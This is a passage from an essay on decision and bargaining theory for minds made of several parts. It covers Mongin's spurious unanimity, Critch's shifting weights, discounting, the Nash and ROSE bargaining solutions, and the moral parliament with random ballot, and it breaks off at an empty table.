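Both men prefer plan A, John because he expects pepperoni and David because he expects anchovy. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity, where people agree on what to do but for conflicting reasons.

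A whole that averages everything will not share the two men's preference for plan A. With equal weights and a 50% chance of a home win, both plans are worth 2.25. Adding a free drink to plan B would make the pair choose B, even if both men cared so little about the drink that they still preferred A.

Changing the pair's estimate only shifts the conflict to another plan. If the pair puts the chance of a home win at 60%, it prefers plan A. But suppose the cook will serve pepperoni only if the home team wins and a ten-sided die shows eight or less, and anchovy otherwise. The chance of pepperoni is then 64% according to John, 16% according to David and 48% according to the pair. Both men prefer this plan to its reverse, but the pair prefers the reverse. The pair could avoid this conflict by adopting John's probability for the match, but it would then ignore David's opinion of the teams.

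Mongin proved in 1995 that the difficulty is general. His theorem uses Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which probabilities are an agent's own judgements. It assumes that the parts and the whole all satisfy Savage's axioms, and its technical conditions require, roughly, that the parts have different probabilities and rank some outcomes in opposite ways. If the whole must prefer whatever all the parts strictly prefer, it has to adopt the probabilities or the utilities of a single part. Under these assumptions, no whole can meet the stronger condition that it also be indifferent when every part is, and follow any part whose preference no other part opposes.

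Mongin blames the Pareto condition. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to their fast-growing neighbour. Some expect it to bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, which they would welcome. Others value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside organisation no reason to fund the bridge, because the organisation can take its reasons only from the people, and their reasons conflict.

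One could apply the Pareto condition only to choices where the parts agree on the probabilities. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) describes a theorem of this kind by Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler, in which the whole's utility is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs.

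Agreement on probabilities can be spurious too, as Pivato and Tchouante show with an example. Ann and Bob both start out giving a 49% chance to *r*, 2% to *s* and 49% to *t*. Ann then privately learns that *t* is false, and Bob privately learns that *r* is false. Each now gives "*r* or *t*" a 96% chance, so both favour a plan that works in those two cases, and averaging their beliefs leads to the same choice. But their combined evidence leaves only *s*, where the plan fails. A mind whose parts can talk to each other should have them share their evidence before averaging their beliefs. Sharing conclusions may be enough. In a similar example by Mongin, with balls drawn from an urn, two people correct themselves as soon as each hears the other's conclusion.

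### Weights that follow the evidence

People can still disagree after learning each other's beliefs and goals. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied two such players who want to build one machine to act for both of them. He kept the Pareto condition but dropped the idea that the machine should have a single set of probabilities.

The players choose a policy, which specifies what the machine will do after every possible series of observations. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would raise one player's expected utility without lowering the other's, with each player judging by their own beliefs. Since the machine can choose between policies at random before it starts, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the two players' expected utilities.

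This looks like Harsanyi's sum, but the two expectations now use different probabilities. A player's expected utility is an average over all the series of observations the machine might make, and each series counts in proportion to the probability this player gives it. Once the machine has made a particular series of observations *h*, its next action can affect only the terms for that series. It therefore has to maximise

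*w*₁ × *P*₁(*h*) × E₁(*u*₁ | *h*) + *w*₂ × *P*₂(*h*) × E₂(*u*₂ | *h*)

where *P*₁(*h*) is the probability that player 1 gave in advance to these observations, given the machine's actions, and E₁(*u*₁ | *h*) is player 1's expected utility in the light of them. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it does this at every step for some pair of starting weights. If the players have the same beliefs, *P*₁(*h*) and *P*₂(*h*) are equal, the weights stay in the same ratio, and Harsanyi's formula returns.

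The weights can shift quickly. Suppose two parts start with equal weights, and one gives each of ten observations a probability of 0.6, whatever came before it, while the other gives each 0.4. The ratio between their weights becomes (0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If the first part had instead given 0.6 to six of the observations and 0.4 to the other four, and the second part had done the reverse, the ratio would be 2.25 to 1.

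John and David start with equal weights, and a home win shifts them to 0.8 for John and 0.2 for David. Pepperoni is then worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8 to the pair, and anchovy only 1.4. If the home team fails to win, the weights are reversed, and anchovy beats pepperoni by 2.6 to 2.2. The pair therefore follows plan A, which both men preferred to its reverse. With fixed weights, it would serve the same pizza whatever the result, unless the two pizzas scored exactly the same. Tossing a coin beforehand between "always pepperoni" and "always anchovy" would give John 2 and David 2.5. Each man does better under plan A, judged by his own beliefs, with 2.6 for John and 2.8 for David.

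In effect, the machine settles a bet between the players. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares it to a person who arbitrates a bet about Michael Jackson's birth year. The year doesn't affect anyone's plans, but once the bet is on, it determines who gets the money. The paper also uses a cake-sharing example to show that fixed weights can leave both players worse off.

Mongin's theorem doesn't apply to John and David because their shared preference between pepperoni and anchovy now depends on who won the match, and Savage's axioms rule out such preferences. The pair can still look like a single agent, though a strange one. Critch shows that a Pareto-optimal policy is also the best policy for an agent that is unsure which of two worlds it lives in. In one world, player 1 is right about the facts and player 1's goal is the correct one to pursue, and in the other the same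 is true of player 2. As evidence comes in, one part of the mind loses a bet to another, but the agent as a whole would seem to be learning what is worth wanting. Critch suggests that for a human who worked like this, the shift might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

Mongin's complaint applies to such bets, since John and David cannot both be right about the match. But Critch's theorem concerns what the parts would agree to, and each of them expects to gain. Pitis objects to such bargains on more practical grounds, arguing that relying on the parts' beliefs produces worse results if the agent that acts for them is better informed than they are. This may matter less in a distributed mind whose parts have shared their evidence, since anything the whole knows is presumably known to some part. Critch assumes that the parts have nothing left to learn from each other, but admits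 that this is often unrealistic. If Bob had seen things that Alice had not, she might offer him some of her weight in exchange for the information.

### When the parts differ in patience

Parts that agree on all the facts can still differ in how much they care about the future. Economists express this with a discount factor. If it is 0.9, a reward tomorrow counts for 90% as much as the same reward today, and a reward the day after for 81%.

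Pitis gives the example of a procrastinator with two parts, one that values work and one that values play. A day of play is worth 0.5 to the play part, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3 to the work part, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The whole simply adds up the two parts' values for each plan.

| Plan | Play part | Work part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
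| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the same sum gives the same answer every day, so the procrastinator never starts work, which is the worst of the four plans.

The sum fails here because the whole is not dynamically consistent, meaning that today it ranks tomorrow's options differently from how it will rank them tomorrow. Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose the parts and the whole are all dynamically consistent expected utility maximisers, and the whole satisfies Pareto indifference. Suppose also that the rule for combining the parts must handle any preferences they have, including different discount factors, and that each part must be able to affect the result. If there are at least three policies, none of them a mixture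 of the other two, then no preference that ignores the past can meet all these conditions. Roughly, when one part is indifferent between two policies, the whole has to discount the future as the other part does. The same holds with the parts swapped, so the whole would need two discount factors at once.

The whole can avoid this problem by multiplying each part's weight by that part's discount factor after each step. When the procrastinator has played for one day, the play part's weight is 0.5 and the work part's is 0.9. Playing for another day before starting work is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the procrastinator starts work. With this method, the reward for a day of play depends on how much time has already passed. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, call such rewards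 non-Markovian. An agent needs to store only one extra number per part to keep track of them.

With these discount factors, weights that start equal reach a ratio of (0.9 / 0.5)⁵, or about 19 to 1, after five steps. Unlike the weights in Critch's theorem, they shift without any evidence and always towards the more patient part.

### Resetting the weights

A mind that starts every day with equal weights may not carry out its own plans. Jackson and Yariv (2011) show this in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, a working paper that appeared as a journal article in 2015, with a couple called Constantine and Patience. Constantine's discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. They can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow. Taking the 10 gives a total of 20, and waiting gives 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they don't wait. If the choice is between 10 each tomorrow and 15 each the day after,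 the totals are 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they plan to wait. But if they reset their weights overnight, they will face the first calculation in the morning and take the 10.

The paper's main theorem covers much more than weighted sums. It assumes that the parts have different discount factors and all experience the same stream of consumption. If the whole has a sufficiently smooth utility function, respects every unanimous preference and is time consistent, it must follow one part's preferences and ignore all the other parts, except any with exactly the same preferences.

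The theorem depends on what "time consistent" means. Jackson and Yariv require that the ranking of two streams stay the same when both move to a later date. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that this combines two demands, and that a mind can carry out its plans without meeting both. They prove that a weighted sum of parts with different discount factors never overturns its own plans if and only if each weight shrinks in proportion to that part's discount factor, as in Pitis's solution. The sum treats every day alike if and only if the weights stay constant. Constantine and Patience can therefore keep to their plans or treat every day alike, but not both.

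People who decide for others seem to make each decision anew. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, subjects chose payments for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects were more impatient about immediate payments than about later ones, and fewer than 2% were time consistent.

Many individuals show the same bias, and Jackson and Yariv suggest that a person with several motives may be a group of this kind. If a population's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an equally weighted sum of its members' goals multiplies the value of a reward *t* days away by 1 / (1 + *t*). This is hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe impatient people. The match is suggestive, but it does not show that people have several motives with different discount factors.

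### Whether a part that has lost its weight is silenced

A part with one fifty-eighth of its rival's weight still has its beliefs and its goal. It is silenced only if it can no longer affect any choice, and it can still decide matters about which its rival is indifferent. Otherwise, it gets its way only if it would gain more than 58 times what its rival would lose. No choice between two of John and David's toppings comes close to that, so the loser would get his way only in a tie or a finely balanced gamble.

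A part that lost weight through bad forecasts can regain it. Ten further observations, each with a probability of 0.6 according to the losing part and 0.4 according to its rival, would make their weights equal again. The losing part also knew the risk and accepted it because it expected to win weight from its rival. It gave the ten observations that reduced its weight a joint probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. It is like someone who has lost a bet, and its dissent is preserved. The exception is a part that gave a probability of zero to something that then happened. Its own overconfidence has silenced it, because its weight falls to zero and no later evidence can restore it.

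An impatient part cannot regain influence this way. After ten steps the ratio of 19 to 1 has grown to about 357 to 1, and nothing the mind observes will reverse the trend. Whether this is unfair depends on what the part received earlier. Millner and Heal describe twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ten years later Ada has spent much more of hers. A planner who kept the sisters' original weights would now move money from Bertha to Ada, although Ada has less only because she chose to spend early. The procrastinator's play part is worse off than Ada. Judged from the first day, it gets 0.5 out of a possible 1, but from the second day on it gets nothing, however much it still wants to play.

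Its agreement on the first day is therefore a weak defence. Pitis notes that dynamic consistency gives the preferences of the first period control over all later ones, and argues that people should not be stuck with their ancestors' wishes. His compromise, historical discounting, lets the weights drift back towards their starting values, or towards new ones if preferences have changed. In one example, the procrastinator gradually comes to value an occasional day of play. Judged by the standards of the first day, a rigid plan of one day's play and then endless work is worth 3.200. With a slow drift, the procrastinator plays for a day, works for 50 and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.198 by those standards. At least in this example, a mind can let the losing part influence its decisions again and still achieve almost all the value of the original plan.

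None of these theorems determines the starting weights. As Critch points out, a policy that serves player 1 and ignores player 2 is also Pareto optimal. A part that starts with a weight of zero has no influence even before the first observation, and would have no reason to accept the arrangement if it could get anything on its own.

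## Bargaining between parts

A mind that maximizes a weighted sum of its parts' utilities can leave one part with nothing, even if every part has some weight. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who described an agent's goals as bargaining subagents in *Coalitional agency* (2024), illustrated this in 2025 with the example of dividing a cake. Alice and Bob are two parts of a mind, and each one's utility is the fraction of the cake they get. If Alice's utility has a weight of 0.51 and Bob's has 0.49, each piece adds more to the total when it goes to Alice, so she gets the entire cake. If Bob has the larger weight, he gets it all. With equal weights, every division has the same total, so the tiniest incentive could shift the whole cake from one to the other.

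Most people would cut the cake in half or toss a coin for it. If the weights are equal, the whole may do either, but it has no reason to prefer either to giving Alice everything. Bargaining theory provides a reason by taking into account what each part would get without a deal.

### The Nash solution

The disagreement point is what each part gets if they fail to agree. A part's gain is its utility under an agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point. In 1950 John Nash proposed choosing the agreement with the largest product of gains, from among those that leave no part below its disagreement point. For two parts, this means maximising

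(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are their utilities under the agreement, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their utilities without one.

Suppose Alice and Bob both get nothing if they fail to agree. If Alice gets a fraction *x* of the cake, the product of their gains is *x* × (1 − *x*). This is 0 if either of them gets everything, 0.24 if they divide the cake 60–40, and 0.25, the maximum, if they halve it. Now suppose Alice could get 0.2 of the cake without a deal. The product becomes (*x* − 0.2) × (1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 0.6. Alice then gets 0.6 and Bob 0.4, so each gains 0.4 from the deal.

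Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten would multiply every product by ten, so the same agreement would still have the highest product. The parts therefore don't need a common scale of utility, as they would for a weighted sum. Nash proved that his solution is the only one that leaves no possible gains unused, treats parts in the same situation alike, doesn't depend on the units of utility, and doesn't change when unchosen options are removed.

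Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky (1975) replaced the last of these conditions. Their solution for two parts considers the most that each could gain without pushing the other below its disagreement point, and gives both the same fraction of that maximum, as large as possible. When Alice can secure 0.2 alone, each part could gain at most 0.8 and gets half of that, so the division is again 0.6 to 0.4. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes a general reason why the two solutions agree. If the parts have enough of a shared currency to pay each other for any change, both solutions maximise the total surplus and split it equally.

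The solutions differ when extra cake matters less and less to one of the parts. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives an example that can be pictured as another cake. Alice's utility is still her share, but Bob's is his share raised to the power 0.4, so a fifth of the cake gives him more than half the utility he would get from all of it. The paper compares the two classic solutions with its own rule, which scales each part's utility from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at its best acceptable option, then maximises the sum of these scaled utilities.

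| Solution | Alice's share | Bob's share | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Sum of rescaled utilities | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Bob gets less than half the cake under all three, because he is easily satisfied. He would do better to hide this. If he convinced Alice that his utility equaled his share, the Nash solution would give him half the cake, and his true utility would be 0.76.

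### Preferring a coin toss to either outcome

Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, treats Nash's product as one case of a wider principle. He recommends maximising geometric averages, which multiply quantities, in many situations where decision theorists usually maximise arithmetic averages, which add them. For two parts whose weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ sum to 1, the geometric average is

*u*₁ ^ *w*₁ × *u*₂ ^ *w*₂

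with both utilities measured from the disagreement point. If the weights are equal, this leads to the same choice as the Nash solution. If Alice has a weight of 2/3, she gets exactly 2/3 of the original cake, where a weighted sum would have given her all of it. Copying a part still helps its side. With nine extra copies of Alice, all of whom enjoy the same slice equally, her side would get ten elevenths of the cake, but Bob would keep the rest.

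In *respecting your local preferences*, Garrabrant imagines an agent that is two thirds a wish to save the world and one third a wish to play video games. The agent might be in any of five kinds of world. Time spent on saving the world is twice as likely to succeed in the second kind as in the first, three times as likely in the third, and so on. To maximize the geometric average of the two parts' utilities, the agent plays all the time in the two kinds where its work would achieve least and works all the time in the other three. This plan replaces its first idea, which was to spend all its time saving the world because 2/3 is bigger than 1/3. The part that wants to save the world cares about it astronomically, but multiplying that part's utilities by any positive number doesn't change the best plan.

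Both parts benefit from bargaining over all five cases together. If they bargained separately in each kind of world, the agent would work 2/3 of the time in every kind. The world-saving part would then get 10 out of a possible 15, compared with 12 from the single bargain. The game-playing part would get 1.67 out of a possible 5, compared with 2.

Multiplying utilities can also make a mind prefer a coin toss to either of its outcomes, as it did with John and David's two prizes. The same happens if Alice and Bob cannot cut their cake. The geometric average of their expected utilities is 0 if either of them is simply given the cake, but ½ if a fair toss decides who gets it.

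Such a preference conflicts with the independence axiom, under which an agent that prefers one option to another still prefers it when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Giving Alice the cake for certain is the same as two half chances of giving it to her. The coin toss replaces one of these with a half chance of giving it to Bob. By independence, a mind that prefers the toss to giving Alice the cake must prefer giving it to Bob over giving it to Alice. But it also prefers the toss to giving Bob the cake, so by the same reasoning it must prefer giving it to Alice over giving it to Bob.

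Garrabrant keeps the preference and rejects the axiom, because he thinks a rational agent can care about fairness between its parts. He illustrates this with a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. There is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California. He would like that option best, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. The following numbers are consistent with this example.

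| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If California were not an option, the couple would choose Boston. With an 80% chance of California and Boston as the fallback, Alice's expected utility is 2 and Bob's is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, for a product of 17.6. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice's rises to 2.2 and Bob's falls to 8.2, for a product of about 18. The couple therefore plans on Atlanta if the offer falls through. Alice gets her preference in that case because Bob already does well in most of the possible futures.

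A trader might try to exploit this by charging the couple a penny to switch to Boston after the offer falls through and only Atlanta and Boston are left. This would look like a money pump, because the couple could have planned on Boston for free. Garrabrant replies that the couple won't pay. It sticks to the plan it made with California in mind, because the fairness it cares about includes what could have happened.

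Some of Garrabrant's readers thought the example could be reconciled with independence. One suggested treating "Atlanta after losing the job offer" and "Atlanta when there was never an offer" as different outcomes. A single utility function can then represent all the couple's choices, just as distinguishing two ways of arriving in New York made the traveller's preferences consistent. But the ranking of the new outcomes comes from the bargain, so predicting the couple's choices still requires knowing about Alice and Bob. Another reader argued that the couple should move to Boston and have Bob compensate Alice, which could leave both better off. Garrabrant accepts this where compensation is possible, but assumes it isn't possible for a decision as big as moving house.

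He also argues that natural selection might have inclined people towards geometric averages, because gamblers who follow the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up with all the money, given enough time. The rule is to bet the fraction of one's wealth that maximises its geometric average. In *local memes against geometric rationality* he describes his case as far from sound. Even if it succeeded, it would concern how one agent's wealth grows over time, not how two parts divide a cake.

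### Whether efficient parts become one maximiser

Ngo's critics replied that the parts should want to merge into a single maximiser. The parts have no reason to settle for an agreement that is not Pareto optimal. As with Critch's two players, every Pareto-optimal agreement maximises some weighted sum of the parts' expected utilities, as long as the parts can randomise. If Bob is easily satisfied, as in Peitler and Schlag's example, then with the right weights only one division of the cake maximises the sum. If he isn't, and the weights are equal, the parts can toss a coin once to decide which of them the merged agent will serve.

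One critic defended equal weights even for the original cake. One part will usually need fewer resources per cake than the other, though nobody may know in advance which. Suppose the mind's whole budget can provide either 1.1 cakes for one part or 1 for the other, and Alice and Bob are equally likely to be the part that could get 1.1. A maximiser with equal weights gives the whole budget to that part, so each can expect 0.55 cakes. Splitting the budget equally would give each an expected 0.525. Parts that care only about their expected amount of cake would choose the maximiser, even though one of them will end up with nothing.

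To test the argument from efficiency, suppose that Alice and Bob bargain over a chocolate cake and a lemon cake, taking each cake as it arrives. The whole chocolate cake is worth 4 to Alice and 1 to Bob, while the lemon cake is worth 1 to Alice and 4 to Bob. If they fail to agree on a cake, neither gets any of it. The Nash bargaining solution splits each cake in half, so Alice gets a utility of 2 from the chocolate cake and Bob gets 0.5.

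The weights that support this division follow from the product of the gains *g*₁ and *g*₂. A small change that adds *δ*₁ to Alice's utility and *δ*₂ to Bob's changes the product by about

*g*₂*δ*₁ + *g*₁*δ*₂

At the Nash solution, no available change can make this positive, so the solution maximises a weighted sum in which Alice's weight is *g*₂ and Bob's is *g*₁. Dividing both weights by *g*₁*g*₂ gives 1/*g*₁ for Alice and 1/*g*₂ for Bob, so each part's weight is inversely proportional to its gain. The weights are 1/2 for Alice and 2 for Bob with the chocolate cake, and 2 for Alice and 1/2 for Bob with the lemon cake.

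An observer who saw only the chocolate cake being halved could describe the mind as a maximiser that gives Bob four times Alice's weight. But that maximiser would have given Bob the entire lemon cake, and no fixed weights would make a maximiser halve both cakes. The observer therefore has to see both decisions to tell that the parts bargained.

But the example also supports the critics. Alice and Bob each get a total of 2.5 by halving both cakes, whereas they would each get 4 if Alice took all the chocolate cake and Bob all the lemon. They would agree to this if they bargained over both cakes at once, and a maximiser with equal weights would choose it too. An observer can tell from the halved cakes that there are two bargainers only because they missed this better deal. They will act like a single maximiser from then on if they can foresee every decision and settle them all in one agreement,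 but they may never do so if they decide each matter as it comes up.

Ngo answered that real parts can seldom make the grand agreement, because it would have to specify an outcome for every situation the mind might face, and nobody can list them all. *Coalitional agency* gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get his soul into heaven, and who later realises that souls and heaven do not exist. A bargain that gave this goal a fixed weight would leave him following ever more convoluted hypotheticals about what would matter if God did exist.

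Ngo also saw problems with the merged agent that serves whichever part is cheaper. Each part would have reason to exaggerate how hard it is to provide for. A part that learned it would get no more cake would have a strong incentive to break the deal. Outsiders could also interfere. If one of Alice's friends offered the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice ate them, the agent might start spending Bob's money on Alice's pies.

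Ngo therefore thinks that parts should bargain over methods of making decisions, which they can apply to cases they did not foresee, and preferably over methods that reward honesty. The Nash solution does not reward honesty, since Bob could gain by hiding how easily he is satisfied. Ngo's answer does not challenge the mathematics of efficient agreements. Its strength depends on how well a mind's parts can see ahead, check one another's claims and hold one another to a deal.

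### Whether one ranking can reproduce the bargain

Instead of letting the parts bargain, the whole could rank all the available lotteries by some rule and choose the best. Peitler and Schlag asked whether such a rule could satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, including independence, and always rank highest exactly those lotteries whose utilities the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution selects. They proved that no rule can do this for either solution.

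Their proof uses the same conflict as the example of the cake that Alice and Bob cannot cut. Both solutions select only agreements that give each part an expected utility of ½, so they select a fair coin toss over giving the cake to either part for certain. The toss must therefore rank above both of its outcomes, which violates independence. This is consistent with Ngo's critics, because a sum with equal weights ranks the toss at the top only in a tie with every other way of allocating the cake. Maximizing that sum therefore does not single out the fair one.

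Peitler and Schlag reach the opposite conclusion from Garrabrant, keeping independence and replacing the two bargaining solutions with their own rule, a sum of rescaled utilities. This rule ranks the options on any one menu as an expected utility maximiser would, but its weights can change when the menu changes. They defend such changes with an example by the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest may leave the last apple in the basket but take the same apple when there is a second one beside it.

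The rule does not solve the problem of the original cake, however. Suppose that Alice can secure 0.2 by herself. Each part could gain at most 0.8 from an agreement, so the rule divides both gains by 0.8. The sum is then

(*x* − 0.2) / 0.8 + (1 − *x*) / 0.8 = 1

for every division that gives Alice at least 0.2. Alice keeps her fallback, but the whole is otherwise indifferent, as it was with equal weights. If it is to prefer an equal split of the gains to all the alternatives, it has to give up independence or find a reason that is not in the parts' utilities.

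### Threats

Under the Nash solution, Alice gets 0.6 of the cake if she can secure 0.2 alone. She can also do better by making disagreement worse for Bob. Suppose neither can get any cake alone, but Alice can reduce Bob's utility to −0.5 if they fail to agree. The product of their gains is now *x* × (1 − *x* + 0.5), where *x* is Alice's share. It is largest when *x* is 0.75, so Alice gets three quarters of the cake without having to carry out her threat. A part that could ruin the whole mind's sleep would have the same kind of advantage over parts that could not.

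With three or more parts, some of them can threaten to make a deal without the others. Ray and Vohra (2024) argue that such threats should work differently from a disagreement point. They maximise the product of the parts' gains, as Nash did, but rule out any agreement that gives a group less than it could secure on its own. Suppose three parts with no individual fallback are dividing a cake, and two of them could secure 0.6 of it between them. An equal split already gives this pair 2/3, so their threat changes nothing. If they could secure 0.8, the product would be largest with 0.4 for each of them and 0.2 for the third part. Treating the same threat as a disagreement point of 0.4 each would leave the third part with only about 0.07.

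The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor has tried to find bargaining solutions that reward threats less. One existing solution for parts that can pay each other is the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains that it is calculated from an imagined fight in which each side tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's. The parts then move from the result of this fight to the best joint outcome and split the improvement equally. Hurting the other side counts as much in the fight as helping oneself, so a side that can do more harm gets a better deal.

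Suppose that Bob controls what the mind does, and Alice can only pay him, perhaps with concessions on other matters. Bob has three options.

| Option | Bob | Alice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own favourite | 41 | 10 | 51 |
| The best joint outcome | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| A threat against Alice | 35 | −40 | −5 |

The threat gives Bob the largest lead over Alice, so the CoCo value starts from there. Moving to the best joint outcome adds 75 to their total utility, and they split this gain equally. Bob ends up with 72.5 and Alice with −2.5. If Bob could lower Alice's utility under the threat to −140, he would get 122.5.

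Diffractor's alternative, the ROSE value, gives Bob 41, which is what he could get by considering only his own preferences. Alice gives him just enough to choose the best joint outcome, and she keeps the other 29. Bob's threat gains him nothing, however bad it is for Alice, because he would not carry it out for its own sake.

ROSE stands for random-order surplus extraction. When both parts can act, one imagines that a coin toss decides who moves first. If Alice moves first, she picks an action and pays Bob to respond in the way that is best for the two of them together, instead of the way that is best for him. The most she can keep in this way is her extractable surplus, *S*_A. Bob then persuades her to accept this amount in exchange for joining in the best outcome overall, and he takes what remains. If he moves first, the roles are reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives Alice

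½ × (*T* + *S*_A − *S*_B)

where *T* is the largest possible total and *S*_B is Bob's extractable surplus. In the example, this is ½ × (70 + 29 − 41) = 29.

Under ROSE, Alice gets a better deal if she can do without Bob, but not if she can merely hurt him. Suppose she gains a button that destroys some of Bob's utility. Pressing it lowers what they can achieve together by as much as it lowers what Bob can achieve for himself. Alice can extract the difference between these two amounts, which stays the same, so the button doesn't help her. ROSE therefore divides the original cake equally even if Alice can make Bob miserable when they disagree. If she can secure 0.2 by herself, she still gets 0.6, because Bob can no longer credibly ask for more than 0.8.

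The CoCo value satisfies action monotonicity, the condition that a part never does worse by gaining an extra option, such as a threat. ROSE values give up this condition to resist threats. *Coalitional agency* notes that this resembles Garrabrant's rejection of independence and asks whether there is a deeper connection, but does not establish one.

ROSE does not stop every kind of threat. Alice might invent an action that ruins only the responses that favour Bob, leaving him unharmed if he gives her what she wants. This threat can still gain her something, but how much depends on what she would gain by carrying it out, not on how much it would hurt Bob. If she would gain 10 and he would lose 100, he has to give her about 10 to make her refrain. When the parts have no common currency, a bargaining problem may also have several ROSE solutions, and the parts then have to bargain over which to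 use. Diffractor could not prove that a solution always exists in games of this kind. In bargaining problems, every ROSE solution, unlike the Nash solution, is guaranteed to be at least as good for both parts as tossing a coin and letting the winner choose any outcome the loser would accept rather than walk away.

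## Voting and lotteries among parts

When bargaining among its parts ends without a deal, a mind often still has to act, and a vote lets it decide. The best-known proposal for holding votes inside one mind comes from moral philosophy, where the voters represent theories of right and wrong.

### The moral parliament

A person can be unsure whether it is wrong to eat meat. Philosophers call her degree of confidence in a moral theory her credence in it. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that she imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. Bostrom published a brief sketch of the idea in 2009, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it more fully.

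Their example is Kira, who has to choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence between four moral views:

| Moral view | Credence | Dishes it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of pigs matters too, but not that of clams | 30% | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Curry |
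| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine, curry |

If Kira followed the view she finds most likely, she would order the pie. If she picked the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Both methods ignore how much is at stake. If only human welfare matters, a worse dinner is a small loss, whereas on the other three views ordering the pie is a serious wrong. In a parliament of 100 delegates, 60 would firmly oppose the pie, 10 the linguine and none the curry. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would most plausibly settle on the curry, though the example doesn't give enough detail for a definite answer.

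Kira could also score each dish on each view, weight the scores by her credences, and add them up. She would probably still get the curry. But suppose she has a tiny credence in a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person. That theory's scores could be so extreme that they determined nearly everything she did. In the parliament, the theory's few delegates have only a few votes, however high the stakes. They can trade votes on minor matters for votes on the ones most important to them. Bostrom imagined someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in maximising total happiness, who gives part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise lives selfishly.

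*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) develops a version of the parliamentary model based on bargaining theory. Newberry and Ord kept the vote, so they had to choose a voting rule.

### Majority rule and random ballot

Under majority rule, a party with more than half the delegates has no reason to bargain. Heitzig and Simmons (2020) point out in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* that even a faction with 49% of the votes may be unable to influence any decision. Majority votes can also run in cycles, which Newberry and Ord regard as a major defect of parliaments like Kira's. If the delegates decide one issue at a time, they may make a series of choices that is worse than another series according to every theory. A single vote on everything Kira will ever do would prevent this, but she could never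 work out the result.

Newberry and Ord favour a rule they call proportional chances voting. After a period of bargaining, each delegate votes for one option, and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. One way to do this is to put all the ballots in a hat and draw one, so the rule is also known as random ballot.

In the five-part mind described earlier, two parts lost all ten decisions to the other three. Under random ballot, they would have a 2/5 chance of winning each decision, so they could expect to win four of the ten, their proportional share. Their chance of losing all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Every part would also influence every decision, because changing its vote would move 20 percentage points of probability from one option to the other.

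These gains come with two drawbacks. An option that nearly every part dislikes can win if even one part votes for it. The mind also loses the protection against money pumps that it had with vetoes. Suppose a trader keeps offering to swap John and David's pizza for the one they don't have, pepperoni or anchovy, for a penny, and they flip a coin to choose whose ballot counts. On average, half the flips will pick the man who wants the swap. After twenty offers, they will have paid about ten pennies and will still have one of the same two pizzas.

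### Voting for a compromise

Newberry and Ord favour a lottery mainly because it encourages compromise. Alfie and Bettie, the couple with linked brains, disagreed about whether to sign a contract for a house today or wait for a survey. They could compromise by signing today with a clause that lets them withdraw if the survey finds a serious fault. Suppose each values their own favourite at 1, the other's at 0 and the compromise at 0.7. They put 100 ballots in a hat, 60 of them Alfie's and 40 Bettie's.

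| How they vote | Alfie's expected value | Bettie's expected value |
|---|---|---|
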